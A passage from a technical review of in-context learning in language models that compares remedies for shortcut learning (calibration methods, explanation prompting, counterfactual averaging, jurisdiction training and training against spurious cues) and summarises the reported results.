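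None of these studies planted a misleading feature, so it is unknown whether better use of definitions would protect a model against the input-cue shortcut.

### Short definitions and no definitions

The prompts in the 2025 study always included the full instruction and all the class definitions, so the study tests reshuffled labels but provides no evidence about minimal task descriptions.

The follow-up did vary the description, on new tasks with symbols as labels. Terse definitions barely changed the score of the new reshuffled version of Audio Flamingo 3, which went from 53.4 with the original wording to 52.6, but the version trained on changing symbols fell from 66.3 to 60.2. When Agrawal and Ganapathy replaced the definitions with one demonstration per class, the scores fell to 24.8 and 33.6, respectively. Both models had been trained with definitions and no demonstrations.

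## Remedies that keep the meaningful labels

Renaming and reshuffling labels discard information that often helps, and neither method targets misleading cues in the texts. Other remedies keep labels like "positive" and "negative" but change, for example, the model's output probabilities, the demonstrations, the query or the training.

### Dividing out a preference for one label

A model may favour one label whatever text it has to classify. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures this preference by putting a query without content after the usual demonstrations. As Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, describe it, the content-free queries are "N/A", an empty text and a marker for a masked word. Write p̂(y) for the average probability of label y on these queries and p(y) for its probability on a real one. The calibrated prediction is the label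 with the highest value of

p(y) / p̂(y).

As an invented example, suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 when the query is "N/A" and 0.6 when it is the review of the cold curry. Then

- positive: 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86
- negative: 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33

and the answer changes from "positive" to "negative". With two classes, calibration only moves the threshold. This model now has to give "positive" a probability above 0.7, instead of 0.5, before that becomes its answer. In terms of log-odds, calibration subtracts the same constant, log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85, for every query.

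Calibration helps against a general preference for one label, but not against the input-cue shortcut. Suppose the four demonstrations lead a model to add 2 to the log-odds of "positive" when a review mentions food and to subtract 2 when it doesn't. Calibration shifts the log-odds of every review by the same constant, so it can't correct both errors. It also leaves the order of the reviews unchanged, so if the curry review ranks above a favourable hotel review, it still does afterwards.

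Dividing by p̂ makes a content-free text equally likely to get each label. This is reasonable when the classes are about equally common or equally important. But if 90% of a forum's posts are harmless, a model's bias toward "harmless" may be partly justified, and removing it could lower accuracy.

### Random words from the task's own texts

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that even "N/A" is not neutral, since calibrating GPT-J with it made the model lean towards "positive" on sentiment tasks. They also found that the vocabulary of a task can create a preference that can't be detected with "N/A". On a dataset of tweets, some of them hateful, GPT-J had no preference when the query consisted of random English words. When the words came from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two classes are nearly balanced.

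They call this domain-label bias and measure it by

½ Σ | p(y | random English words) − p(y | random words from the task) |,

which is about 0.45 for the tweets. It is a form of the label-word shortcut, since it depends on what the model associates with the word "hate" from pretraining.

Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with strings of random words from the task's texts. Each string is as long as the average text, and p̂ is the average over 20 strings. About 50 unlabeled texts are enough for a stable estimate.

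Fei and colleagues tested this with eight demonstrations and no instruction, on 24 datasets for GPT-J and 12 for GPT-3. The table shows the models' average macro-F1 scores for each type of task.

| Task type | Domain-label bias | GPT-J: original | "N/A" | Task words | GPT-3: original | "N/A" | Task words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | lowest | 31.8 | 35.2 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
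| Sentiment and topic | mostly low | 64.0 | 67.5 | 72.2 | 67.3 | 72.1 | 74.2 |
| Detection (hate, irony and the like) | highest | 40.6 | 38.8 | 52.4 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 57.1 |

For GPT-3, the gain grows with the bias, from nothing on inference tasks to 11 points on detection tasks. For GPT-J, inference gains almost as much as detection, so the method must also correct other preferences there. The published average gains of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3 are evidently relative, since the scores for individual datasets imply gains of about 10 and 8 points. For GPT-3, those scores imply a relative gain of about 13%. On the tasks with the most bias, Fei and colleagues report gains of up to 37% for GPT-J and 35% for GPT-3.

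One of their experiments compares calibration with renaming the labels. On the hateful tweets, replacing "neutral" and "hate" with "X" and "Y" removed the domain-label bias and improved GPT-J's uncalibrated score. But after calibration with task words, the original label words did best. Renaming evidently removed both the useful and the harmful associations of "hate", while calibration kept more of the useful ones.

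These gains may not carry over to newer models. Reif and Schwartz tested ten models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned, on 279 tasks. Calibration with "N/A" brought little or no improvement and increased the bias of instruction-tuned models. Calibration with task words helped when there were few or no demonstrations, but mostly failed on instruction-tuned models given eight or more. They got better results by estimating the bias from the model's predictions on the demonstrations, leaving each one out of the prompt in turn.

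Calibration requires a few extra queries per prompt and access to the model's probabilities, which providers of closed models often don't give. Renaming labels requires neither, so anyone can do it with any model.

### Correcting for what the demonstrations are about

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, also use the demonstrations to estimate a model's bias. They start from the idea that the content of demonstrations can influence a model regardless of their labels. They wrote four prompts for AG News with the same labels in the same order. In each prompt, all the articles related to a single theme (business, sport, world affairs or technology), whatever their labels. On a balanced set of test articles, GPT-J gave the label matching the prompt's theme 5 to 9 percentage points more probability than it gave that label with the other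 prompts.

To correct for this, Jang and colleagues take each demonstration text xᵢ in turn and ask the model to classify it from the remaining ones, which gives Pᵢ(y). They do the same after shuffling the words of xᵢ, which gives Qᵢ(y) and mainly reflects the associations of single words. They then divide the probabilities for a real query by

p̂(y) = (1/K) Σ [λPᵢ(y) + (1 − λ)Qᵢ(y)],

where K is the number of demonstrations and λ is usually 0.5. These are GPT-J's average macro-F1 scores on 27 datasets with eight demonstrations. The arbitrary labels are numbers.

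| Correction | Original labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| "N/A" in place of the shuffled texts | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Random words from the test set in place of the shuffled texts | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Full method (λ = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Intact texts only (λ = 1) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Shuffled texts only (λ = 0) | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The method also raised the score of a larger model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, by 15% with the original labels and by 9% with arbitrary ones. It needs no texts beyond the demonstrations, and with eight demonstrations it takes only 16 extra queries per prompt. Even after correction, replacing the original labels with arbitrary ones lowered GPT-J's score by 11 points.

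Dividing by p̂ removes a model's general preference for, say, the label "3" over the label "7", but it can't teach the model anything about the texts. Jang and colleagues conclude that their method improves a model's ability to learn new mappings from demonstrations, and the gain with arbitrary labels seems to support this. A simpler explanation is that the model had already learned part of the mapping, and its preference for one number hid this.

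The correction also does not remove a cue that is evenly balanced across the demonstrations. Suppose a model has learned the food cue from the four reviews and gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 for each review that mentions food and 0.2 for the others. The average probability is 0.5 for each label, so dividing by it leaves every prediction unchanged, including the wrong one for the curry.

### Explanations for every possible label

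Another approach has the model give reasons before it answers. In X-ICL (He et al., 2024), each demonstration includes a short explanation of its label. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) extends this to X²-ICL, in which each demonstration has an explanation for every possible label, including the wrong ones. The prompt instructs the model to explore the reasons for all the labels and pick the label with the most valid reasoning. A person writes only one explained example per label, and GPT-4o generates the rest from these.

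One test item describes an American football player who was born in 1953 and played nine seasons. According to the second sentence, he played until he was 52. With X-ICL, GPT-4o answered "neutral" because the text doesn't specify when he played. With X²-ICL, GPT-4o also had to consider "contradiction". It worked out that he would have been playing in 2005 and gave the correct answer.

Honda and Oka took eight demonstrations at a time from three standard datasets and tested on eight other datasets that break the usual patterns. Four of these target known regularities in inference data. HANS makes word overlap useless as a cue, NaN contains unusual negations, PISP reverses typical patterns in the second sentence, and ST covers several such cues, including sentence length. Three more are rounds of ANLI, in which people wrote questions intended to make earlier models fail. The last, PAWS, contains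 pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. The table gives average accuracy on these eight datasets, and accuracy on SNLI and QQP, which supplied some of the demonstrations.

| Model | Eight shifted datasets: ordinary | X-ICL | X²-ICL | SNLI: ordinary → X²-ICL | QQP: ordinary → X²-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 91.0 → 90.3 | 83.7 → 78.9 |
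| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.4 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 89.8 → 82.7 | 83.0 → 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 | 71.4 | 75.3 | 87.2 → 84.0 | 81.1 → 81.6 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 70.3 | 72.7 | 74.8 | 85.5 → 80.5 | 81.1 → 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion) | 58.9 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 59.6 → 66.1 | 74.3 → 74.2 |

X²-ICL raised average accuracy on the shifted datasets for every model, but it often lowered accuracy on data similar to the demonstrations, including a drop of more than 10 points for Phi-4 on QQP. Ordinary regularities help on such data, so some loss would make sense if the method weakens reliance on them.

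The gains are weaker evidence than they appear that the method counters the input-cue shortcut. On HANS, the cleanest test of a single cue, GPT-4o improved by only 0.8 points, though Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by 12. Many of the other questions are hard, and careful reasoning helps with hard questions whether or not a cue is involved. On ANLI, asking GPT-4o to think step by step, without any explanations in the demonstrations, worked about as well as X-ICL, and X²-ICL scored about two points higher. None of the tests used a planted cue, and Weber and colleagues found that a few ordinary examples rarely pass on the biases of the dataset they come from, so any bias the method corrects probably comes from pretraining rather than from the prompt.

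The main advantage is that the user doesn't need to know the cue, the class balance or the model's probabilities. The method keeps the label words meaningful and needs them to be, because the model has to generate an argument for each label. In the hospital example, explanations would therefore help only if they made clear that "positive" refers to the test result.

With GPT-4o on SNLI, X²-ICL cost $0.0043 per item and took 1.83 seconds, compared with $0.0009 and 0.38 seconds for an ordinary prompt. Renaming labels costs almost nothing, but Honda and Oka found no benefit on ANLI from arbitrary symbols with a brief description. The cost of X²-ICL also grows with the number of labels, so a task with 18 dialogue acts would need 18 explanations per demonstration.

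### Editing the cue and averaging

If the user knows the cue, a more direct remedy is to change it in the query and see whether the prediction changes with it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, create one version of each test text for every possible value s of the cue, with everything else unchanged. They then average the model's predictions:

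f(x) = Σ wₛ · p(y = 1 | x with the cue set to s).

The weights wₛ add up to 1. As long as they don't depend on which value the original text had, neither does the result.

For Tang and colleagues' planted sentence, this would mean classifying each review once with "This is a shortcut." and once without it. Suppose the sentence occurs in 95% of the positive training reviews and 5% of the negative ones, and that the opinion in one review makes "positive" 30% likely. A model that has learned these frequencies multiplies the odds of 3 to 7 by 19 when the sentence is present and divides them by 19 when it is absent, so it gives "positive" a probability of 0.89 with the sentence and 0.02 without it.

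Equal weights would give 0.46. The best weights are the shares of training reviews with this opinion that had and lacked the sentence. The first share is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32, and

0.32 × 0.89 + 0.68 × 0.02 ≈ 0.30,

which is the right probability. But the user would need to know the training data to choose these weights. Suppose instead that the sentence had been in 99% of the positive reviews and 21.5% of the negative ones. The model could then give the same two probabilities, 0.89 and 0.02, for a review that is 64% likely to be positive. The model's answers don't distinguish the two cases. Unlabelled test texts don't either, because they don't show which label the sentence used to accompany, and that link may have changed since training.

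Matton and colleagues offer two ways to avoid this. The first weights each edited text by the probability the model assigns to it, which is correct if the model's text probabilities match the training data and the edits differ only in the cue. The second weights all edited texts equally. Under the paper's assumptions, equal weights rank texts in the same order as the best weights, although the probabilities themselves are off. A selection procedure uses unlabelled data to check whether the first option looks safe, and uses equal weights if it doesn't.

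They tested six models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, a model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the cue is a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the second, a model decides from a biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue is gender. The correlation between cue and label was 95% in fine-tuning and reversed in the test. The table gives AUROC, the probability that a random example of class 1 gets a higher score than a random example of class 0. Guessing gives 0.5. The fine-tuning here trained only the answer.

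| Method | Mathematics, fine-tuned | Occupation, fine-tuned | Mathematics, not fine-tuned | Occupation, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.077 | 0.378 | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.077 | 0.378 | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Averaging, equal weights | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Averaging, model's weights | 0.654 | 0.814 | 0.621 | 0.793 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 | – | – |

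Contextual calibration does not change AUROC, as must be the case if it only moves the threshold. Averaging does much better and, for occupation, matches training on balanced data. Of these remedies, it provides the best evidence that the input-cue shortcut can be reduced without changing the label words. The mathematics scores of 0.6 to 0.7 are modest, perhaps partly because the problems are hard for models of this size. When fine-tuning also covered the input texts, the model's own weights gave a higher AUROC than equal weights on both tasks (0.745 and 0.930).

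The main limitation is that the user has to know the cue and its possible values and be able to edit it without changing anything relevant. An opinion at the end of a prompt is easy to replace, and Anthropic's Claude Opus edited the gender in the biographies. The food in "The curry was cold and tasted of nothing" is hard to replace without risking a change in the opinion, because "cold" is a complaint about curry but not about beer.

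Each query also needs one call per cue value, plus any calls for editing. Renaming takes less computation and requires no knowledge of the cue, but it leaves the cue linked to the class. Matton and colleagues tested cues from training, not from demonstrations. If the cue comes from the prompt, a user who knows about it can add a few examples that pair it with the other label, which takes less work than editing every query.

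### Deciding whether the examples apply

Calibration and editing assume that the demonstrations show the task the user wants. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts whose examples all follow the same false rule. In one prompt, the user presents a personal theory of "motion force", in which force is mass times final velocity divided by time. Three worked examples agree with it. The user then asks for the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that accelerates from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds. The theory gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons.

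Their benchmark has 3,500 such questions from seven fields. Counting only answers that matched either the false rule or the facts, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the facts 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%, with four other recent models in between. Larger Qwen3 models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Removing the examples raised the Qwen3 models' share of factual answers by about 30 percentage points, while removing the statement of the theory raised it by 7.5, so most of the effect came from the examples.

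Li and colleagues call the missing skill jurisdiction, the ability to judge whether a rule in the prompt should govern the answer. To teach it, they fine-tune models on pairs of few-shot prompts. In one prompt the demonstrated rule applies to the query, and in the other the wording indicates that it doesn't, for example because the rule is private or not in use. The correct answer is the same in both, and training uses only that answer, with no label for whether the rule applies. The table compares this method with MetaICL and symbol tuning on the same underlying tasks, again by the percentage of answers that match the facts.

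| Model | No tuning | MetaICL | Symbol tuning | Jurisdiction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.66 | 22.89 | 26.40 | 27.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.51 | 24.26 | 9.77 | 33.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.12 | 22.32 | 8.30 | 36.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.50 | 4.28 | 20.25 | 43.33 |

Symbol tuning made two of the four models much more likely to follow a false rule. A false rule differs from a planted cue, but the result supports the worry that training a model to follow demonstrations also makes it follow misleading ones. Jurisdiction training avoided this effect and produced the best scores on an ordinary test of in-context learning, but all four tuned models still followed the false rule more often than the facts.

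Following the rule may not always be a mistake, either. Someone who explains a theory, works through three examples and asks a fourth question may want the theory's answer, and only words like "actual" suggest otherwise. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the tuned Qwen3-8B rejects any rule described as private. When the prompt made clear that the rule applied, 97% of its answers stayed the same whether the rule was called private or official.

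Jurisdiction training addresses cases where prior knowledge should override the demonstrations, which is the reverse of the label-word shortcut. It doesn't directly target the food cue either, though it might help if a model learned to reject rules that make no sense for the stated task. Li and colleagues did not test this. The training requires access to the model's weights, examples of both kinds of prompt, and wording in each prompt that shows whether the rule applies. A minimal task description would remove that wording, so the two are hard to combine.

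## How the fixes fare when the data change

Most of the remedies so far worked on data that resembled the demonstrations or the training set. A user's data can differ from these in several ways, and a remedy that copes with one difference may fail with another. With S for the cue, x for the text and y for the label:

- The cue changes sides. Food accompanies praise in the demonstrations, but the query is a complaint about a cold curry, so p(y | S) changes.
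- The inputs come from another source. The demonstrations are film reviews and the queries are restaurant reviews, so p(x) changes, while each text keeps the label it would have had before.
- The task is new. Agrawal and Ganapathy trained a speech model on sentiment and tested it on dialogue acts, so p(y | x) changes.

Real test sets often mix these changes. For instance, the datasets Honda and Oka used to test explanations contain both reversed cues and unusual kinds of sentences.

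A task can also be new to different degrees. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with linear regression, where each task is a list of coefficients β and

y = xᵀβ + noise.

A test task can be new but of a familiar kind, with coefficients from the same distribution as in training, or of a new kind, with coefficients from a different distribution. In the second case, the upper bound the paper proves on the error rises in proportion to the distance between the two distributions, though the actual error may rise less.

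### Training a model to ignore a cue

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried to train a model that learns from examples without following irrelevant cues. They trained small transformers from scratch, mostly on images, so the models had no prior knowledge of label words and the experiments isolate the input-cue shortcut.

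The main dataset, Waterbirds, contains 4,795 training images of waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, but the test set removes this correlation. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds form four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately, usually one with an unexpected background. A pretrained image model turns each picture into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The transformer then receives up to 512 labelled embeddings and classifies another. In each class, 10% of the examples have the unexpected background.

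Ordinary training fails for two reasons. First, every training sequence uses the same rule for telling the birds apart, so the model can store this rule in its weights and ignore the in-context examples. The model's worst-group accuracy was about the same with 512 examples as with 2. Second, the query comes from the same biased data as the examples, so training rewards the model for following the background.

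To stop the model from storing the rule, Harutyunyan and colleagues randomly shuffled the 768 numbers for each sequence, using the same order throughout that sequence. The numbers for the same bird then appear in a different order in each sequence, so the model has to infer from the examples which ones matter. This resembles symbol tuning, except that the inputs change instead of the labels. Shuffling greatly increased the model's use of the examples, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still about 5 points below accuracy on the common groups.

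The second technique changes the queries. The examples keep their bias, but the queries come equally often from all four groups. To train the model at every context length at once, Harutyunyan and colleagues insert a query q after each example:

(x₁, y₁, q₁, x₂, y₂, q₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, qₙ)

The model can't look back at earlier queries, so each prediction depends only on the labelled examples before it and the current query. In ordinary training, a model that used only the background could reach a loss of 0.33 nats, the figure calculated above for a food cue that is right 90% of the time. With balanced queries, the background carries no information about the correct label, so such a model can't reach a loss below log 2 = 0.69 nats.

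On the original Waterbirds data, the balanced queries added little once the numbers were in random order, because the embeddings represent the bird much more clearly than the background. A simple classifier trained on 512 embeddings identified the bird with about 95% accuracy and the background with only about 65%. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore made a harder version, Waterbirds-severe, by adding a fixed vector to each embedding for one background and subtracting it for the other. The classifier could then identify the background perfectly, and balanced queries gave a large advantage over ordinary ones.

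### Comparison with ERM and GroupDRO

They compared the trained model with two standard ways of fitting a classifier. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises the average loss over all training examples. GroupDRO minimises the average loss of the group with the highest loss:

max over g of (average loss in group g).

Suppose one classifier is wrong on 2% of common images and 50% of unusual ones, while another is wrong on 8% of each. If 10% of images are unusual, the first classifier's overall error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8%. With error as the loss, ERM would choose the first classifier for its lower average error, and GroupDRO would choose the second for its lower worst-group error. On the full Waterbirds training set, worst-group accuracy was 84.23% with ERM and 92.43% with GroupDRO.

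Given the same examples, the in-context learner had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM and GroupDRO at almost every context length on Waterbirds, and at every length on Waterbirds-severe. It had a considerable advantage, though, because it had already trained on a huge number of sequences from the same dataset, while ERM and GroupDRO started anew on the examples in each context. Its training queries were also balanced, which required knowing every image's background.

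Harutyunyan and colleagues found that ordinary training had the same two failures with a set of face photographs and with natural language inference data. In the language data, words such as "nobody" and "never" are a cue for the "contradiction" label.

### The same model with a different cue

The model trained on Waterbirds learned to ignore one background rather than irrelevant cues in general. The table shows its percentage accuracy on other tasks.

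| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds with the two labels swapped | about 2 points lower overall, 5 in the worst group |
| Waterbirds-severe | 100 in the common groups, 0 in the unusual ones |
| Classifying the background instead of the bird | 54.4 overall, 9.3 in the worst group |
| Telling two bird species apart, no planted cue | 99.7 |
| Telling two kinds of amphibian or mammal apart, no planted cue | 98.5 |

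Swapping the labels had little effect, even though each label had kept its meaning throughout training, so the model was treating the labels as arbitrary symbols. But on Waterbirds-severe it followed the added vector on every image. A model can therefore avoid the label-word shortcut and still depend completely on a cue in the input.

To get a more general learner, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained on many tasks with many cues. They took 191 categories of animals and plants, which can form 18,145 pairs. For each sequence, they picked a pair and copied some of the embedding numbers from each category into a few examples of the other. They varied which numbers they copied, and how many, from sequence to sequence.

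They also added two techniques. In one, each example's label includes the value of the cue, to indicate which feature the model should not rely on. In the other, a quarter of the queries repeat an example from earlier in the sequence, which trains the model to find a matching example and copy its label. This shortened the initial period without progress from about 10,000 training steps to 3,000 and improved accuracy slightly.

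On categories absent from training, the resulting model matched or beat ERM and GroupDRO when given 32 or more examples. It also beat them on Waterbirds, which was entirely new to it. But it failed completely on Waterbirds-severe, where the older methods still gave meaningful results. When Harutyunyan and colleagues varied the strength of the added vector, the model kept working until the vector was about 40% as long as an average embedding. Training on varied cues evidently helps with new cues of a similar kind and strength, but much less with a cue that dominates the input.

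Balanced queries would be a natural addition to symbol tuning, which also rewards models for using cues that hold throughout a dataset. But someone would first have to decide which features are irrelevant and annotate them.

### New labels for a familiar rule

If a model can learn that "foo" means praise, it might seem able to learn any new task from a prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, dispute this. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on an artificial task that separates the rule from the name of the label. Each input x is a list of 20 random numbers, and each label is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, at position

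⌊0.4 wᵀx⌋ + s.

The brackets mean rounding down. The weights w and the shift s stay the same within a prompt and change between prompts. If wᵀx is 5.2, for example, the first part is 2. The label is then entry 102 if s = 100 and entry 3002 if s = 3000. Computing wᵀx corresponds to judging the sentiment of a review, and s corresponds to the choice of "foo" or some other symbol as its label.

One model was trained on values of s from 100 to 200, another on values up to 1,000, and a third on values up to 2,000. Only the third did well on values from 3,000 to 3,100, whose labels were not in any of the models' training data. Training on more varied labels had enabled it to use new ones, which supports the idea behind symbol tuning.

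Wang and colleagues then replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one at test time. All three models failed, and the one trained on the most varied labels did no better than the others, even though the right label appeared among the examples. The researchers conclude that the ability to use abstract labels appears only without distribution shift. More precisely, after varied training, an unfamiliar rule hurt performance but a shift in the labels did not.

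When a random linear rule assigned words to ten labels, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the same words and labels recurred in the prompt and it only had to look up the matching pair. A GPT-2 model trained on the random rule learned it well, so the task was possible. The Llama-3-8B results fit Gao and Gao's experiments, in which language models could attach arbitrary labels to sentiment and topic but not to the third letter of a word.

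This is fairly encouraging for the hospital's letters, because a positive test result is a familiar concept and a model should be able to learn a new symbol for it.

### How varied the training tasks have to be

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how much of a space of tasks a model must be trained on before it can handle the rest. Each task is again a linear rule, this time with ten weights. The weights form a vector of length 1, so every task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. Goddard and colleagues trained transformers only on tasks within an angle φ of a fixed point, then tested them on tasks at all angles, up to the opposite side of the sphere.

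When φ was below about 120°, the models did well on new tasks from the training region but worse on tasks outside it. Above that angle, they did about equally well everywhere. With noisy labels, this threshold was about 135°. A perfect Bayesian learner that assumed all tasks came from the training region would never have generalised outside it like this, because it would always pick a rule from that region.

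An angle of 120° sounds like two thirds of the sphere, but it covers far more in ten dimensions. The share of the surface within φ is

∫₀^φ sin⁸t dt / ∫₀^π sin⁸t dt,

which is about 94% for 120° and over 99% for 135°. Full generalisation therefore required training on nearly all the possible tasks, although the missing ones were also the least similar to those in the middle of the training region. Partial generalisation came much earlier. From φ = 45°, which covers less than 1% of the surface, the models already did better on the far side than the Bayesian learner.

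When trained on too few distinct tasks, the models memorised them and failed on new ones, even inside the training region. Generalising to the whole sphere required both many tasks and a wide range of them. For symbol tuning, this suggests that 22 similar datasets may be less useful than 22 more varied ones. These experiments used small models and linear rules, though, so the angles have no counterpart in language tasks.

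Variety also has a drawback. With only a few examples, models trained on a narrow region did better within it than ordinary linear regression, because their training had already narrowed down the likely tasks. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, describe a similar trade-off for training distributions with many rare, extreme tasks. Such distributions make it easier to select the right task after a shift, but they reduce accuracy when examples are scarce. This trade-off may partly explain why the smallest symbol-tuned model lost accuracy with ordinary labels.

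### Nonsense instructions and shifted inputs

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested many kinds of prompt on inputs that differed more and more from the examples in the prompt. The nine tasks were mostly yes-or-no problems from computer science, such as whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros. The language models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, each given up to 100 examples. Some prompts had a clear instruction, some had none, and others had random words instead, which de Wynter calls "word salad".

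Averaged over all tasks and numbers of examples, accuracy was about 53% with a clear instruction and 40% with random words. Most of the gap came from prompts with few examples. As examples were added, accuracy with random words rose faster and came close to accuracy with a clear instruction. Average results were best with 50 to 100 examples. With two examples and no instruction, the models did worst on five of the nine tasks, partly because their answers had the wrong format.

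De Wynter explains this with Bayes' rule. A prompt contains one instruction, and its influence shrinks as more examples add evidence. A user could therefore replace a description with many varied examples, but not with many confounded ones, because those don't distinguish the intended task from others.

To test the effect of distribution shift, de Wynter generated five test sets whose probabilities differed from those of the examples by 0 to 0.85. Accuracy fell on average for every kind of prompt in the main results. The table gives the average slope of accuracy across these test sets.

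| Prompt | Slope |
|---|---|
| No instruction | −0.4 |
| Clear instruction | −0.5 |
| Instruction optimised by the model | −0.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −1.4 |

If these are percentage points per step from one test set to the next, the total loss is about 2 points for most prompts and 5 to 6 for step-by-step reasoning. These declines are modest, though the figure for reasoning varied widely between models and tasks. Leaving out the instruction barely changed how well the models handled shifted inputs.

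De Wynter attributes the decline to spurious features in the examples, citing as part of the evidence that GPT-4o's accuracy fell less under shift when all the labels were random. But the test labels were random too, so no model could do better than guessing and there was hardly any accuracy to lose. The experiments also included no planted cue to show which feature the models followed. De Wynter did not test reasoning models but expects them to do better, though still to have trouble with shifted inputs.

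### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Examples can also mislead models when every label is correct and the instruction is clear. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 labelled film reviews, after altering some of the reviews and updating their labels to match. For example, they changed a statement that a film was wonderful into a statement that the reviewer "can't say" it was, and changed the label from positive to negative. They left the test reviews unchanged and included an instruction to classify sentiment with each example and query. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the smaller models.

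| Altered examples out of 32 | Llama-2-7B, random positions | Llama-2-7B, nearest the query | Llama-3.1-8B, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 98.2 |
| 16 | 94.7 | 92.3 | 96.9 |
| 24 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 94.9 |
| 28 | 72.9 | 58.1 | 88.6 |
| 32 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 66.0 |

Replacing the reviews with neutral facts, such as "the sun rises in the east", hurt performance only mildly, so the models did not simply forget the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that they learned to reverse the apparent sentiment. If every example looks like "I can't say this film is wonderful", a model can answer correctly either by judging what the sentence means or by giving the opposite of "wonderful". The second rule fails on an ordinary review. This is much like a planted cue, except that it comes from the examples' wording.

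The table supports this explanation. Ordinary reviews separate the two rules, and including four among the 32 examples raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama-2-7B and almost 23 for Llama-3.1-8B. They helped Llama-2-7B much less when the altered reviews were nearest the query. The practical advice for prompt writers is to include some examples worded like the texts the model will receive, and to put them near the end.

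Arbitrary labels would probably make matters worse here, because they would replace a word that favours the right rule ("positive") with one that favours neither ("foo"). Qiu and colleagues did not test this.

Newer and larger models lost little accuracy. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models were almost unaffected on the film reviews. On hard logic problems, where the altered examples contained irrelevant facts in a shuffled order, Gemma-4-31B fell from 85.9% to 84.6% and Qwen3.5-27B from 87.1% to 86.6%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its 53.0% without any examples. Losses in a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters are therefore a poor guide to losses in the best current models, at least for this kind of shift.

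### Images that contradict what a model expects

A model shown a picture of a three-legged peacock often answers that it has two legs. The model recognises the animal and recalls the usual number. This resembles the label-word shortcut. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples in the prompt can correct this error. They used normal and altered pictures in five tasks, including counting legs and naming the shape of a traffic sign.

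With 16 examples, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 27.2 percentage points for Qwen3-VL 235B and by 15.1 for the 32-billion-parameter version. On normal pictures, it rose by 2.9 points for the larger model and fell by 1.6 for the smaller one. If the examples had mainly taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture. The examples also lowered counting accuracy on normal pictures by 6 to 7 points in both models.

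The prompts in this main test named the objects. A separate control replaced the names with placeholders such as "target object" so that the wording could not cue the usual answer. Accuracy also rose with more examples in the control, but the large gains on altered pictures did not depend on hiding the names.

They depended on the right examples, though. Where possible, half of the pictures in each prompt were altered, so a dog with five legs might appear with the answer "5". Such a picture separates counting the visible legs from recalling the usual number. With sixteen ordinary animals, both methods would have given the same answers, and this experiment gives no reason to think such examples would have helped.

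Wang and colleagues also tried removing the source of the expectation. They gave the model no examples and blocked the parts of its image representation that identified the animal. This raised counting accuracy by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and from 40.9% to 58.8% for Gemma-4 31B, a larger gain than from blocking the same number of random parts. Of these image experiments, this one is the most similar to renaming a label. It shows that removing a misleading association can help by itself when the model already has the skill it needs.

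Examples did little where the skill was weak. They did not reliably help the model count 8 to 16 simple shapes, even though nobody expects a particular number of shapes in such a picture. Smaller models also gained less, and the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging the direction of objects fell by 11.5 points on altered pictures.

### The test that is still missing

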